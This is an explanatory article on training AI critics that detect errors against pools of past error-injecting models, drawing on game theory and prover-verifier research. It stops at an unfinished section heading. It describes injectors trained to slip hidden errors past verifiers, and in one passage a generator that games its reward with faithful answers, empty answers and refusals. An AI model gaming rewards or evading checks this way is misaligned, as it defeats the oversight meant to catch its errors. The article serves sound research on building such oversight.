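# Training error-finding critics against pools of past error injectors

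## Critics, error injectors and why an old opponent might matter

A critic is a model trained to judge whether a piece of work contains an error, and often to locate the error and explain it. The work may be a mathematical solution, a computer program or an answer based on a document. Developers use critics to help people check what language models write, to steer a model away from a bad step while it solves a problem, and to supply the reward when training other models.

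Training a critic takes many examples of flawed work with the flaw marked, and these take a lot of work to collect. Someone has to read a long solution, find the mistake and describe it, and that reader may overlook the mistake or find that there was none. A developer who inserts an error into correct work already knows where it is, so labelling it takes almost no extra work. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, mostly on programs in which paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs and described each one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The people who graded the critiques also agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug.

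McAleese and colleagues conceded that bugs inserted by people differ from those models make, and left training a bug-inserting model to future work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, suggested that a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions might serve this purpose. Such a model is an error injector, which turns correct work into work with a hidden error. Papers also call it a sneaky generator, a sneaky prover or a bug injector. If its reward depends on getting errors past the critic, it keeps moving towards errors the critic does not yet catch.

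The injector's changes make it useful, but they also change the critic's training data. A critic trained only on the newest errors may lose the ability to catch older, easier ones. One remedy is to save the old injectors and keep training the critic against them.

### One round of training

A round is one cycle of updates to the injector and the critic. It begins with correct work, such as a textbook solution or a program that passes its tests. The injector rewrites part of it, and a separate check determines whether the rewritten part is wrong. If it is, the change counts as a valid error. The critic reads the result without being told whether anything has changed, and gives a verdict. Both models receive a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts their weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely.

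*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a simple set of rewards. Its critic judges a mathematical solution one step at a time.

| What the critic reads | Its verdict | Critic's reward | Injector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid error | correct | −1 | +1 |
| A valid error | incorrect | +1 | 0 |
| A failed insertion (the step is still right) | correct | +1 | −1 |
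| A failed insertion (the step is still right) | incorrect | −1 | −1 |
| Untouched correct work | correct | +1 | none |
| Untouched correct work | incorrect | −1 | none |

The injector does better to plant a real error and have the critic catch it than to leave the step intact. The last two rows keep the critic honest. If it saw nothing but errors, it could flag everything and collect +1 each time. Juneja and colleagues therefore make half of the critic's training steps correct ones. Write *c* for the catch rate, the share of valid errors that the critic detects, and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct work that it wrongly flags. With half the steps wrong and half right, the critic's average reward is

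½(2*c* − 1) + ½(1 − 2*f*) = *c* − *f*.

A critic that flags everything has *c* = *f* = 1 and scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more of the genuine ones, so a change in the catch rate means little unless the false-alarm rate has stayed the same.

The injector's reward varies more from one project to another. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector of claims that a source document does not support. The detector runs ten times on each planted falsehood, and the generator gets a higher reward the less often the detector catches it. A falsehood caught once in ten runs gets 0.9, but one that is never caught gets zero. This is meant to produce errors that are hard but still possible for the detector to catch.

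### Is the error an error?

An injector can cheat by leaving the work correct. As Yang and colleagues explain, this happens in their setting when the generator writes a faithful answer, the detector rightly passes it on most runs, and the reward rule counts this as a win for the generator. The answer then enters the training data labelled "hallucinated", and the detector loses reward for correctly passing it.

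The researchers defended against this with two checks. A response earns a reward only if it omits the known right answer or names people, places or things that appear in neither the question nor the document. The generator also got around these checks, by writing empty answers and refusals, which passed because they contain no right answer. The researchers then added a penalty of −1 for such responses.

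Code allows a cleaner check because a computer can run it. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains a bug fixer rather than a critic, keeps an injected bug only if the target tests pass beforehand, the change applies within set limits, the target tests then fail, and certain other tests still pass. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which also trains a fixer, likewise gives it a bug only after the bug has passed a consistency check.

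Mathematical solutions usually can't be checked by running them. Juneja and colleagues compare the altered step with the correct original using symbolic algebra, numerical evaluation and similar tests, and reject rewrites that stray too far from the original wording. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, instead have a solver model finish the problem from both versions. They keep a pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

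The check, whatever its form, should not tend to miss the same errors as the models it checks. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests written after the code, which tend to copy its faults, caught 14% of faults, while independently written tests caught 25%. It also cites a finding that wrong answers accepted by one AI judge were also accepted by judges from other model families. By this standard, the safeguards of Yang and colleagues are only partly independent. String matching is independent, but the model that looks for paraphrases of the right answer is the same base model that the generator and the detector both started from.

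### One solution, three rounds

One example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The 8 multiples of 12 are counted in both groups, so a correct solution subtracts them once: 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

In round one, the injector changes the last line to 25 + 16 − 8 = 35. The critic misses some errors like this and loses reward, but after enough updates it catches nearly all of them. The injector then earns little reward for wrong sums.

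In round two, the injector deletes the overlap and writes 25 + 16 = 41. The addition is correct, but the solution no longer accounts for numbers divisible by both 4 and 6, so redoing the arithmetic will not reveal the error. The critic has to look for cases that the solution leaves out, and it learns to do this with training.

In round three, the solution again subtracts the overlap, but with a false justification: that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 4 × 6 = 24. There are four multiples of 24 up to 100, so the answer becomes 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. Every sum is correct and no case is missing. The rule is a real theorem, but it holds only for divisors with no common factor, such as 4 and 9. It fails here because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. For example, 12 is divisible by both but not by 24.

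This last error also shows how a validity check can reject a real error. If the same question covered the numbers from 1 to 10, the false rule would give the right count, 3, because neither 12 nor 24 is in range. A check that compared only final answers would discard that solution as harmless, and the critic would never train on the error in its most deceptive form.

The example is invented, but Juneja and colleagues report a similar drift on a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll. At training step 500, their injector miscounted the odd faces. At step 1,000, it misread the rule for changing them. By step 3,000, it did each calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities where the problem called for a weighted one. This is a single problem chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often injectors develop this way.

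### Forgetting, cycling and narrowing

After round one, the critic flagged solutions like the one that ends in 35. If it accepts such solutions after round three, and its false-alarm rate is unchanged, it has forgotten how to detect their error.

This can happen because the critic's reward under latest-only training, where it sees errors only from the current injector, doesn't depend on how well it catches wrong sums. Its average reward in round three is *c*₃ − *f*, where *c*₃ is the catch rate on round-three errors. An update that helps with misapplied theorems may therefore disturb the weights that detected bad arithmetic without lowering the reward. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with two million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1000 one after another, and lost earlier skills along the way. Mixing in examples of the earlier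 tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model, eliminated the forgetting. A toy model doing three-digit arithmetic is very different from a critic, so whether critics forget as readily is still an open question.

Cycling happens when the injector returns to errors it used before. Once the critic stops catching wrong sums, they earn the injector reward again, and it may go back to them in round four. The critic then relearns arithmetic, perhaps getting worse at checking theorem conditions, and the cycle repeats. The reward curves can still look healthy, because each model keeps improving against the current version of the other. Juneja and colleagues warn that standard gradient methods often cycle in games like the one between their injector and critic, and they add terms to both models' objectives to stabilise training.

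Cycling in this sense requires the critic to forget, but forgetting doesn't always lead to cycling, because the injector may never produce wrong sums again. That is arguably worse for whoever uses the critic. In a cycle, wrong sums return during training and the critic can relearn to catch them. If they never return, the gap stays hidden until the critic is used on ordinary work that contains wrong sums.

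Narrowing is a loss of variety in the injected errors within a single round. Suppose the injector gets the most reward for omitting theorem conditions, so it plants no other kind of error. The critic may catch these errors and retain everything it learned before, but it gets no practice on misread questions or wrong units. Narrowing can happen even in round one, when the critic has nothing to forget, if the injector makes only sign errors.

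In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to resist harmful requests, and they define and measure forgetting and narrowing separately. For narrowing, they sort attacks into fixed categories and divide the entropy of the resulting distribution by its maximum, which gives 1 when the attacks spread evenly and 0 when they all fall into one category. An injector with three kinds of error that used one 90% of the time and the others 5% each would score about 0.36. For forgetting, they replay attacks that once succeeded and average the rise in their success rate. They argue that the two problems reinforce each other, since a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which in turn pushes the attacker back to the same few attacks.

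Their measure of forgetting would need to change before anyone applied it to critics. It compares an attack's present success rate with its rate when it first worked. If a critic learned to catch wrong sums in round one but lost the skill by round three, it would be back where it began and would score zero for forgetting. The baseline should be the catch rate just after the critic trained on those errors.

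### The historical pool

A historical pool is a store of past injectors, or of the errors they produced, on which the critic goes on training. The idea has a forerunner in fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. With a pool, the critic's average reward in round three becomes

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ − *f*,

where each *w* is the share of the inserted errors that comes from that round's injector, and the shares add up to one. Forgetting how to check a sum now costs reward in proportion to *w*₁. The price is just as visible, since any weight given to old errors comes off the newest ones.

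A pool of past injectors directly addresses forgetting. It also addresses cycling indirectly, because returning to wrong sums doesn't help the injector if the critic still catches them. It does much less to prevent narrowing. Errors from several rounds will usually be more varied than errors from the latest injector alone, but a pool cannot contain a kind of error that no injector ever made. Juneja and colleagues trained their critic on errors from past and current injectors, and it still accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. They suspect that their injector had trouble producing such errors. They included past injectors to prevent forgetting, but did not measure how much this helped, because their ablations (experiments that removed one component at a time) never removed the past injectors.

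A pool can hold checkpoints, which are copies of an injector's weights saved during training, or files of old errors. A checkpoint can plant fresh errors in new problems, but someone has to store and run it. A file of old errors takes less storage and compute, but the critic may memorise it. Whoever builds the pool also has to choose whether to sample past injectors evenly or to favour those whose errors the critic now misses. The pool grows every round, and at some point another old injector may take up more storage and compute without adding anything the critic lacks. Testing whether the pool helped requires errors from each past injector that the critic has never trained on, and a second critic trained only on the latest injector for comparison.

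## What game theory promises from training against past opponents

Fictitious play began as a way to solve games by repeated calculation. Brown described procedures of this kind in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and named this one in a 1951 paper. Solving a game means finding how often each player should use each option so that neither could do better by changing alone. These frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium also determines the game's value, the average payoff each side can secure whatever the other does.

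In fictitious play, each player keeps a record of the opponent's past moves and picks the single move that would do best on average if the opponent drew its next move at random from that record. The opponent then adds that move to its own record. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players move in turn, while almost all later work has them move at the same time. Training that updates the injector and then the critic is closer to Brown's version.

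### A critic with two specialities

Suppose a critic can specialise in arithmetic or in logic, and an injector can plant either kind of error. The critic raises the same number of false alarms with either specialty, and the injector is rewarded for the errors the critic misses. The catch rates below are invented.

| Critic's speciality | Catch rate on arithmetic errors | Catch rate on logic errors |
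|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Logic | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first case, each side trains only against the other's latest version. When the critic specializes in arithmetic errors, the injector plants logic errors, which the critic catches at a rate of 0.2. The critic then retrains to specialize in logic errors, so the injector goes back to arithmetic errors, which the critic catches at a rate of 0.3. The critic returns to arithmetic, and the cycle repeats. The catch rate after each injector update is 0.2 or 0.3.

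A developer could instead keep both critics and pick one at random for each solution, choosing the arithmetic specialist with probability *p*. This mixture catches 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) of arithmetic errors and 0.2*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) of logic errors. The two rates are equal when *p* = 4/11, or about 0.36. The mixture then catches about 52% of either kind, so the injector gains nothing by switching between them. At equilibrium, 5 of every 11 errors it injects are arithmetic.

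Fictitious play approaches these numbers without solving equations. In each round below, the new critic is the best response to the mix of past injectors, and the new injector is then the best response to the mix of critics so far, including the newest. The "average critic" is one drawn at random from all the critics so far, and the "average injector" is defined the same way.

| Round | New critic | Arithmetic specialists so far | New injector's errors | Average critic's catch rate on its weaker side | Best catch rate any critic gets against the average injector |
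|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 1 of 1 | Logic | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Logic | 1 of 2 | Logic | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Logic | 1 of 3 | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | Logic | 1 of 4 | Arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Arithmetic | 2 of 5 | Logic | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Logic | 2 of 6 | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Arithmetic | 3 of 7 | Logic | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Logic | 3 of 8 | Logic | 0.51 | 0.55 |
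| 9 | Logic | 3 of 9 | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In round four, for example, one of the three past injectors planted arithmetic errors and two planted logic errors. A logic specialist does better against that record, so the critic chooses logic again. By round eleven, 4 of the 11 specialists are arithmetic specialists, which is exactly the equilibrium share, but later rounds move the share away from equilibrium.

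Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, in the sense that the last two columns both converge to the value of the game. The value always lies between a figure from one column and a figure from the other, even if they come from different rounds, so rounds eight and nine already put it between 0.5125 and 0.5222.

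The proof goes by induction on the size of the game. Robinson cuts play into long stretches of equal length. If every option of both players is a best choice at some point in a stretch, the players' running totals cannot be far apart at the end of it, because no total can move by more than the largest payoff at each step. If some option is never a best choice during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. The theorem already holds for that smaller game, so the gap between the totals grows only a little. The gap divided by the number of steps therefore approaches zero.

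### The speed of convergence

The difference between the last two columns is the duality gap, the usual measure of how far play is from equilibrium. Robinson's argument gives a very weak bound on how fast this gap shrinks. With *m* options for one player and *n* for the other, the gap after *t* steps is at most of the order of 1 divided by the (*m* + *n* − 2)th root of *t*. For the two-by-two critic game, that is a square root, so shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size could take a hundred times as many steps. With 20 options on each side, it is a 38th root, and the bound is too weak to be useful.

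Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the square-root rate holds for games of every size. Daskalakis and Pan disproved a strong form of this in 2014, but their counterexample depends on breaking ties between equally good moves in an unhelpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then built a game with ten options per player, and no ties after the first step, in which the gap shrinks only with the cube root of *t*. In November 2026 Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no fixed root holds for all games by constructing, for any whole number *k* of 2 or more, a game in which the gap shrinks with the *k*th root of *t*. Their game for the eighth root has 76 options per player, and making its gap ten times smaller takes a hundred million times as many steps.

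These games are constructed so that play converges slowly, and nobody has shown that critic training resembles them. But each step in these theorems is a complete best response, which for a critic means a complete training run. A theorem about the limit is therefore of little use to a project that can run only a few dozen rounds.

### From lists of moves to neural networks

Brown's players choose from a list of moves, so their past play can be recorded as a set of counts, but a neural network has no such list. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced fictitious self-play, which extends Brown's procedure to games that unfold over several moves, such as poker. A neural version followed in 2016. It uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response and supervised learning to train an approximation to the player's historical average, as *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through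 Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises. For critics, this would mean training a second model to reproduce the verdicts of all the earlier critics in equal proportion. That second model, not the newest critic, would stand in for the average in Robinson's theorem.

Many projects follow fictitious play only loosely. Rho and colleagues train simulated robots to box, fence and play air hockey against a pool of their own past checkpoints. They say the method is inspired by fictitious play but isn't an exact implementation. The newest opponent appears in 60 to 80% of episodes, whereas Brown's procedure weights all past opponents equally. After training, the final policy won or drew more than half its games against each checkpoint they tried.

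Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, change the mixture of opponents. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, set out the standard procedure. It begins with a small set of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and enter the results in a payoff table.
2. Compute the equilibrium of that table, which gives each stored policy a weight.
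3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn with those weights.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

The "oracle" is the method that carries out the third step, usually deep reinforcement learning. The procedure builds on an older method called double oracle. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), double oracle differs from fictitious play only in its choice of opponents, using an equilibrium of past policies instead of a plain average.

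This is much quicker in the two-error game. Suppose the critic starts as an arithmetic specialist and the injector plants logic errors. The critic's best response is to specialise in logic, and the injector has no reason to change. With two critics and one injector now in the pools, the equilibrium puts all the weight on the logic critic, so the injector's best response is to plant arithmetic errors. Each side then has both options, and solving the table of catch rates gives exactly 4/11 and 5/11. The drawback is that every catch rate in the table has to be measured, and 20 critics and 20 injectors require 400 of them.

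Training with the equilibrium weights may also allow critics to forget old errors. An old injector whose errors every stored critic catches will normally get no weight, so the next critic trains without seeing those errors. In theory this does no harm, because the older critics stay in the mixture and still catch them. But a developer who keeps only the newest critic can't rely on the older ones. If the new critic has forgotten the easy errors, the next payoff table will show it, and the old injector may regain some weight, but one round late. This is an inference from the procedure, since none of this work trained critics.

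Hennes and colleagues saw something similar in programs that play 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. They had a language model write each new policy as code and tested the results against 43 hand-written bots. The version with the most powerful search was the hardest to beat, losing 25 points in its worst matchup, but it won only 50 points on average. A simpler refinement method lost 38 in its worst matchup and won 160 on average. The error margins of the two worst-case figures overlap, but the difference in average winnings is large. The researchers explain that weak opponents get less weight in the equilibrium, so a strong search mainly produces policies that avoid losing to good ones. The mistakes a critic meets in ordinary use may be more like the weak bots.

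### When the rewards do not cancel

Robinson's theorem covers zero-sum games, but the rewards that Juneja and colleagues gave their critic and injector do not always sum to zero. They add up to 0 when the critic misses a valid error and 1 when it catches one. When the injector fails to make an error and the critic flags the step anyway, both lose and the total is −2.

For valid errors, each side's best choice is the same as in a zero-sum game. The injector's average reward is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the catch rate, and the critic's is 2*c* − 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other. The critic's penalty for flagging untouched work doesn't change this, because the injector can't affect it. If every inserted error were valid, Robinson's theorem would apply.

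Failed insertions break the equivalence. Suppose all the injector's attempts at arithmetic errors succeed but only 60% of its attempts at logic errors do. Against the arithmetic specialist, a wrong sum scores 0.1 on average. An attempt at a logic error scores 0.6 × 0.8 for the valid attempts, less 0.4 for the failures, or 0.08. The injector therefore scores higher with wrong sums even against a critic that catches 90% of them, and the gap is much larger against the logic specialist. So it never plants a logic error, the critic specialises in arithmetic, and play settles on a critic that catches only one logic error in five. A pool of this injector's past versions would contain no logic errors either. The numbers are again invented, but Juneja and colleagues suspected something similar when their critic kept accepting misapplied theorems.

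So fictitious play can converge outside zero-sum games and still reach a bad outcome. Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it converges in such games when each player has two options, although Berger notes that the proof relies on a particular way of breaking ties and that the result can fail when a player is indifferent between options. *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* (Berger, 2003) extended the result, for a continuous-time version, to nearly all games in which one player has two options and the other has any number.

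Fictitious play can fail to converge when each player has three options. Shapley gave an example in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) with nine possible outcomes. Three reward only the first player, three reward only the second, and three reward neither. At equilibrium, each player uses the three options equally often. Under fictitious play, the players move through a fixed cycle of six outcomes, and each visit to an outcome lasts longer than the last. The visits lengthen so fast that the latest one always makes up a large part of the record, so the averages circle the equilibrium without converging to it. Krishna and Sjöström later showed in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998) that, in general, fictitious play in non-zero-sum games cannot converge in a cycle to an equilibrium where both players mix more than two options.

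Shapley thought that fictitious play could fail only in games that combine coordination with competition. The critic's game has both, because the injector and critic compete over valid errors but share an interest in avoiding failed insertions that the critic flags. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this game, but that doesn't show that a real injector and critic would follow Shapley's cycle.

### Which critic gets the guarantee?

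Even where Robinson's theorem holds, it describes only the players' average play over the rounds. Every critic in the nine-round table is a specialist, so an injector that faces only the last one will find an error that critic catches at a rate of just 0.2 or 0.3, as under latest-only training. Berger points out that the moves themselves can settle only at an equilibrium where neither player mixes, and the two-error game has no such equilibrium.

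Wang's account of rock-paper-scissors shows that a player's latest move can differ greatly from its average play. After 900 steps of fictitious play, the player has used the three moves 280, 300 and 320 times, which is close to the ideal third each. It then makes the same move 61 times in a row. An opponent who watched the last few throws could win dozens of times in a row, even though the whole record offers almost nothing to exploit.

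A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore keep the old critics and draw among them, or train one model to imitate them all. The historical pool does neither, because it stores only injectors. Suppose that, in the same example, each new critic responds to all past injectors, while each new injector responds only to the newest critic. The average injector still approaches the equilibrium of 5 arithmetic errors in 11, but the average critic doesn't approach its own equilibrium. Each arithmetic specialist is followed by a logic injector and each logic specialist by an arithmetic injector, so arithmetic specialists end up as 6 of every 11 critics instead of the equilibrium 4. On average, the critics catch about 0.63 of arithmetic errors and 0.43 of logic errors. The plain latest-only cycle, which alternates between the two specialists, averages 0.60 and 0.45. In this game, then, keeping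 a pool of injectors alone leaves critics slightly worse at catching logic errors, their weaker type, than keeping no pool at all. No source contains this calculation for critics, and it assumes that a critic can only be one of the two specialists, but it means that Robinson's theorem can't be the reason to keep a pool of injectors.

The other gap between theory and practice is that a few thousand gradient updates don't yield a best response. *A Weakened Form of Fictitious Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (2000) loosens this requirement by letting players make less than the best choice at each stage. But the quality of the response still matters a lot in practice. When Hennes and colleagues ran policy-space response oracles in the standard way, with deep reinforcement learning as the oracle, the result lost an average of 109 points to the 43 bots and 423 to the one that beat it by the most.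 The versions that wrote code used the same outer loop, and all of them won on average.

### One critic that catches both

The two-error game excludes the most obvious solution, a critic that is good at catching both kinds of error. If we add a generalist that catches 0.9 of arithmetic errors and 0.7 of logic errors, it does at least as well as either specialist on both, so the critic has no reason to mix. The injector then plants logic errors, because those get past more often, and neither player gains by switching. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) similarly assumes, in its theory of a verifier that judges a prover's arguments, that there is a single fixed verifier no prover can fool. The question is then whether training will find it.

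While the injector plants only logic errors, the logic specialist and the generalist earn the same reward, so training against only the latest injector doesn't favor the generalist. In theory, if a pool adds any arithmetic errors, however few, the generalist earns more.

In that case the pool keeps the critic practising a skill that it has room to retain, and the exact mix of past injectors hardly matters. This argument differs from the one based on fictitious play, although both lead to the same training set-up. It seems the better one for large models, because checking a sum and checking a theorem's conditions don't obviously compete for room in a network with billions of weights. None of the game-theoretic work tests that judgement about capacity.

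A limit on false alarms can bring the trade-off back. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which caught more genuine bugs also invented more. If a developer caps the false-alarm rate, a critic that flags every doubtful sum can flag fewer doubtful inferences before it reaches the cap. Even a very large critic faces this trade-off wherever it can't tell correct work from flawed work.

Suppose a critic divides its allowance between checking sums and checking inferences, with diminishing returns on each. Using the whole allowance on one gives the catch rates of the arithmetic or logic specialist. In an invented example, the critic catches 0.3 + 0.6√*s* of arithmetic errors and 0.2 + 0.5√(1 − *s*) of logic errors, where *s* is the share of the allowance used on sums. With *s* at about 0.29, a single critic catches 0.62 of each kind, compared with 0.52 from switching at random between specialists.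 So the critic need not be a mixture even here, but the shares of each error type in the pool now affect which critic training produces. Training on 35% arithmetic errors produces the balanced critic. An even split produces one that catches 0.76 of arithmetic errors and 0.52 of logic errors, and training on logic errors alone produces the logic specialist, which catches 0.3 of arithmetic errors and 0.7 of logic errors.

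## What to keep from past injectors: model weights, their errors or the critic's misses

A historical pool can hold old injectors' weights or a file of the errors they wrote. A smaller option is to keep only the errors that the critic still misses.

Image generation researchers have long saved past outputs. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), a "refiner" network made synthetic images look more real while a discriminator learned to tell them from genuine ones. The discriminator concentrated on the refiner's latest images, which let the refiner reintroduce flaws that the discriminator no longer detected. To prevent this, half of the refined images in each training batch were drawn from a buffer of older ones. The discriminator should reject every image the refiner ever made, because all of them are fake. Saved errors likewise remain valid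 training examples for a critic, since a sum that was wrong in round one is still wrong in round ten.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do much the same with text. Their discriminator separates human writing from a model's. Half of the model's examples are recent, and half come from all of training. The buffer stores only outputs that pass a correctness check, so the discriminator can't succeed just by spotting incorrect answers. None of their main experiments removes the buffer, so its contribution is unknown.

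### Disk space and generation time

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Injectors of this size from twenty rounds take up 280 GB. They are easy to store on disk but awkward to run, because a GPU with 80 GB of memory holds at most five of them.

An adapter, a set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model, is far smaller. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains a model to write convincing wrong solutions using rank-1 adapters on Llama-2-7b, a model of about this size. A rank-1 adapter stores one number for each input and each output of a weight matrix, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the adapter covers every matrix in the model's 32 layers, it has about 2.5 million numbers, or 5 MB. The adapters from twenty rounds then fit in 100 MB, plus one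 copy of the base model.

The errors can take up more disk space than the adapter that generated them. A 500-token solution is about 2 KB of text, so 100,000 of them take up 200 MB, forty times the adapter's size. Disk space is therefore no reason to save errors instead of weights when the injectors are adapters.

Saving time is a better reason to keep the errors. Those 100,000 solutions contain 50 million tokens. If one GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second (an assumed figure), writing them takes about seven hours, or nearly twelve if only 60% of the insertions are valid. Checking them can take longer than planting them if a solver has to run repeatedly on each one, as in Chen and colleagues' check. Saved errors have already been written and checked. Kim and Lee reuse stored solutions from earlier rounds for this reason, and generate only the newest round's.

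### Reading the same errors again

Saved weights take extra time to use but offer more variety. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that adding a single old fake stabilized training in a toy problem where the real data were one point. But the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so the paper judged stored fakes inefficient for complex data. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) compared saved images with images from a saved generator for training a detector of forged faces. With 500 replayed images per earlier task from either source, the generator's images were more varied on all three measures.

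Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested the effect of repeatedly training a language model on a small dataset, using a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model rather than a critic. One copy trained on 579 correct solutions to maths problems about eight times each. Another trained once on each of 4,480 different solutions. A third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different solution nearly every time. All three then solved about 95% of held-out problems.

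The difference appeared only after further training on something else. One pass of ordinary instruction tuning lowered the first model to 86.0%, and a harsher version lowered it to 59.3%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. So the drop came from repeated training on the same texts, not from the small number of problems. Mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented the drop, and five updates of reasoning training almost completely reversed it.

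A critic might behave differently, but it is easy to miscount how often each stored error is repeated. A file of 5,000 errors that supplies 4,000 examples a round will have shown each one eight times after ten rounds. The critic may seem to perform well while the replay continues, but it could get worse when someone fine-tunes it for another task without the old errors. A more direct risk is that the critic learns to recognise particular flawed solutions and still misses the same mistake elsewhere.

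Developers can solve both problems without saved weights. Sheikh's third model also read from a file, which had eight solutions per problem. A large enough file will work because the critic only needs text it hasn't read before. Saved weights are more useful when the run is long or when the developer wants old kinds of error in new kinds of work.

### A verifier trained on every earlier prover

The clearest case of training on a mixture of past opponents is the work of Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. Their verifier scores solutions to grade-school maths problems. A prover, usually a much larger model, writes the solutions, and its prompt sets its role as helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that score highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that score highly. The sneaky prover is an error injector that writes the whole solution instead of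 altering a correct one.

In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. It then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover against it. Both models return to their initial weights at the start of the next round, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

In round 0, all the solutions come from the base prover, which has had none of this training. Later rounds replace some of them with solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, in equal shares. Half of each prover's solutions are correct, and the number of solutions per problem stays constant. Kirchner and colleagues do not give the base prover's share. If it equals the others, the base prover and four trained provers each supply a fifth of the solutions in round 4.

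The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps per round to make its wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. That could have been an accident of the set-up, because one network plays both roles. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers, which were only ever sneaky, against verifiers from five rounds. They tried three rewards:

- The main reward gives a flat penalty to any solution that scores below average. Above the average, it pays the score if the solution suits the role and charges it if not.
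- The gated reward pays the score only for solutions that suit the role, and gives the rest a fixed low value.
- The score-only reward pays the verifier's score whether the solution is right or wrong.

All three kinds of attacker generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The verifier's size made a large difference.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result of training with the main reward |
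|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training is unstable and the prover's solutions degenerate |
| 1/1,000 | Attackers using the main or score-only reward keep succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker succeeds after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier does not become more robust from round to round |

Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor settings caused the failures at either extreme. They also suspect that a prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the two are the same size.

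Later verifiers were better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half the solutions were correct. But each verifier was tested on solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so the solutions changed along with the verifier.

The pattern was less regular when the researchers trained with the other rewards. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. This is probably because the two roles came to write so differently that a very small classifier could tell them apart, which lets a verifier score well by recognising which role wrote the text. With the score-only reward, the prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier in later rounds, though less consistently for the verifier at 1/1,000. When attackers used one of the other two rewards against these verifiers, robustness sometimes rose over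 the rounds and sometimes didn't.

These results are indirect evidence about forgetting. Each attacker starts from the same weights, so it would probably rediscover the easy tricks first. A verifier that had lost its defences against those tricks should be fooled quickly, and the later verifiers mostly weren't.

Kirchner and colleagues don't show that the mixture made robustness rise across rounds, because neither the main text nor the appendices include a run without one. They also tuned the mixture ratio on the 1/1,000 verifier, according to whether robustness rose across rounds, then reused it for other sizes and for the gated reward. A rise at 1/1,000 is therefore partly a product of that choice. The result at 1/100 is more persuasive because they didn't tune the ratio there, but it also lacks a comparison run without a mixture.

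Kim and Lee's later experiments have the same gap, with no reported run on the latest round alone. They also restart both models each round and train the verifier on a mixture of rounds, giving each round twice the weight of the one before. Their sneaky model took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in round two than in round one. When they reproduced a version of the original method, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in round four, and they stopped there.

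### Starting the critic afresh each round

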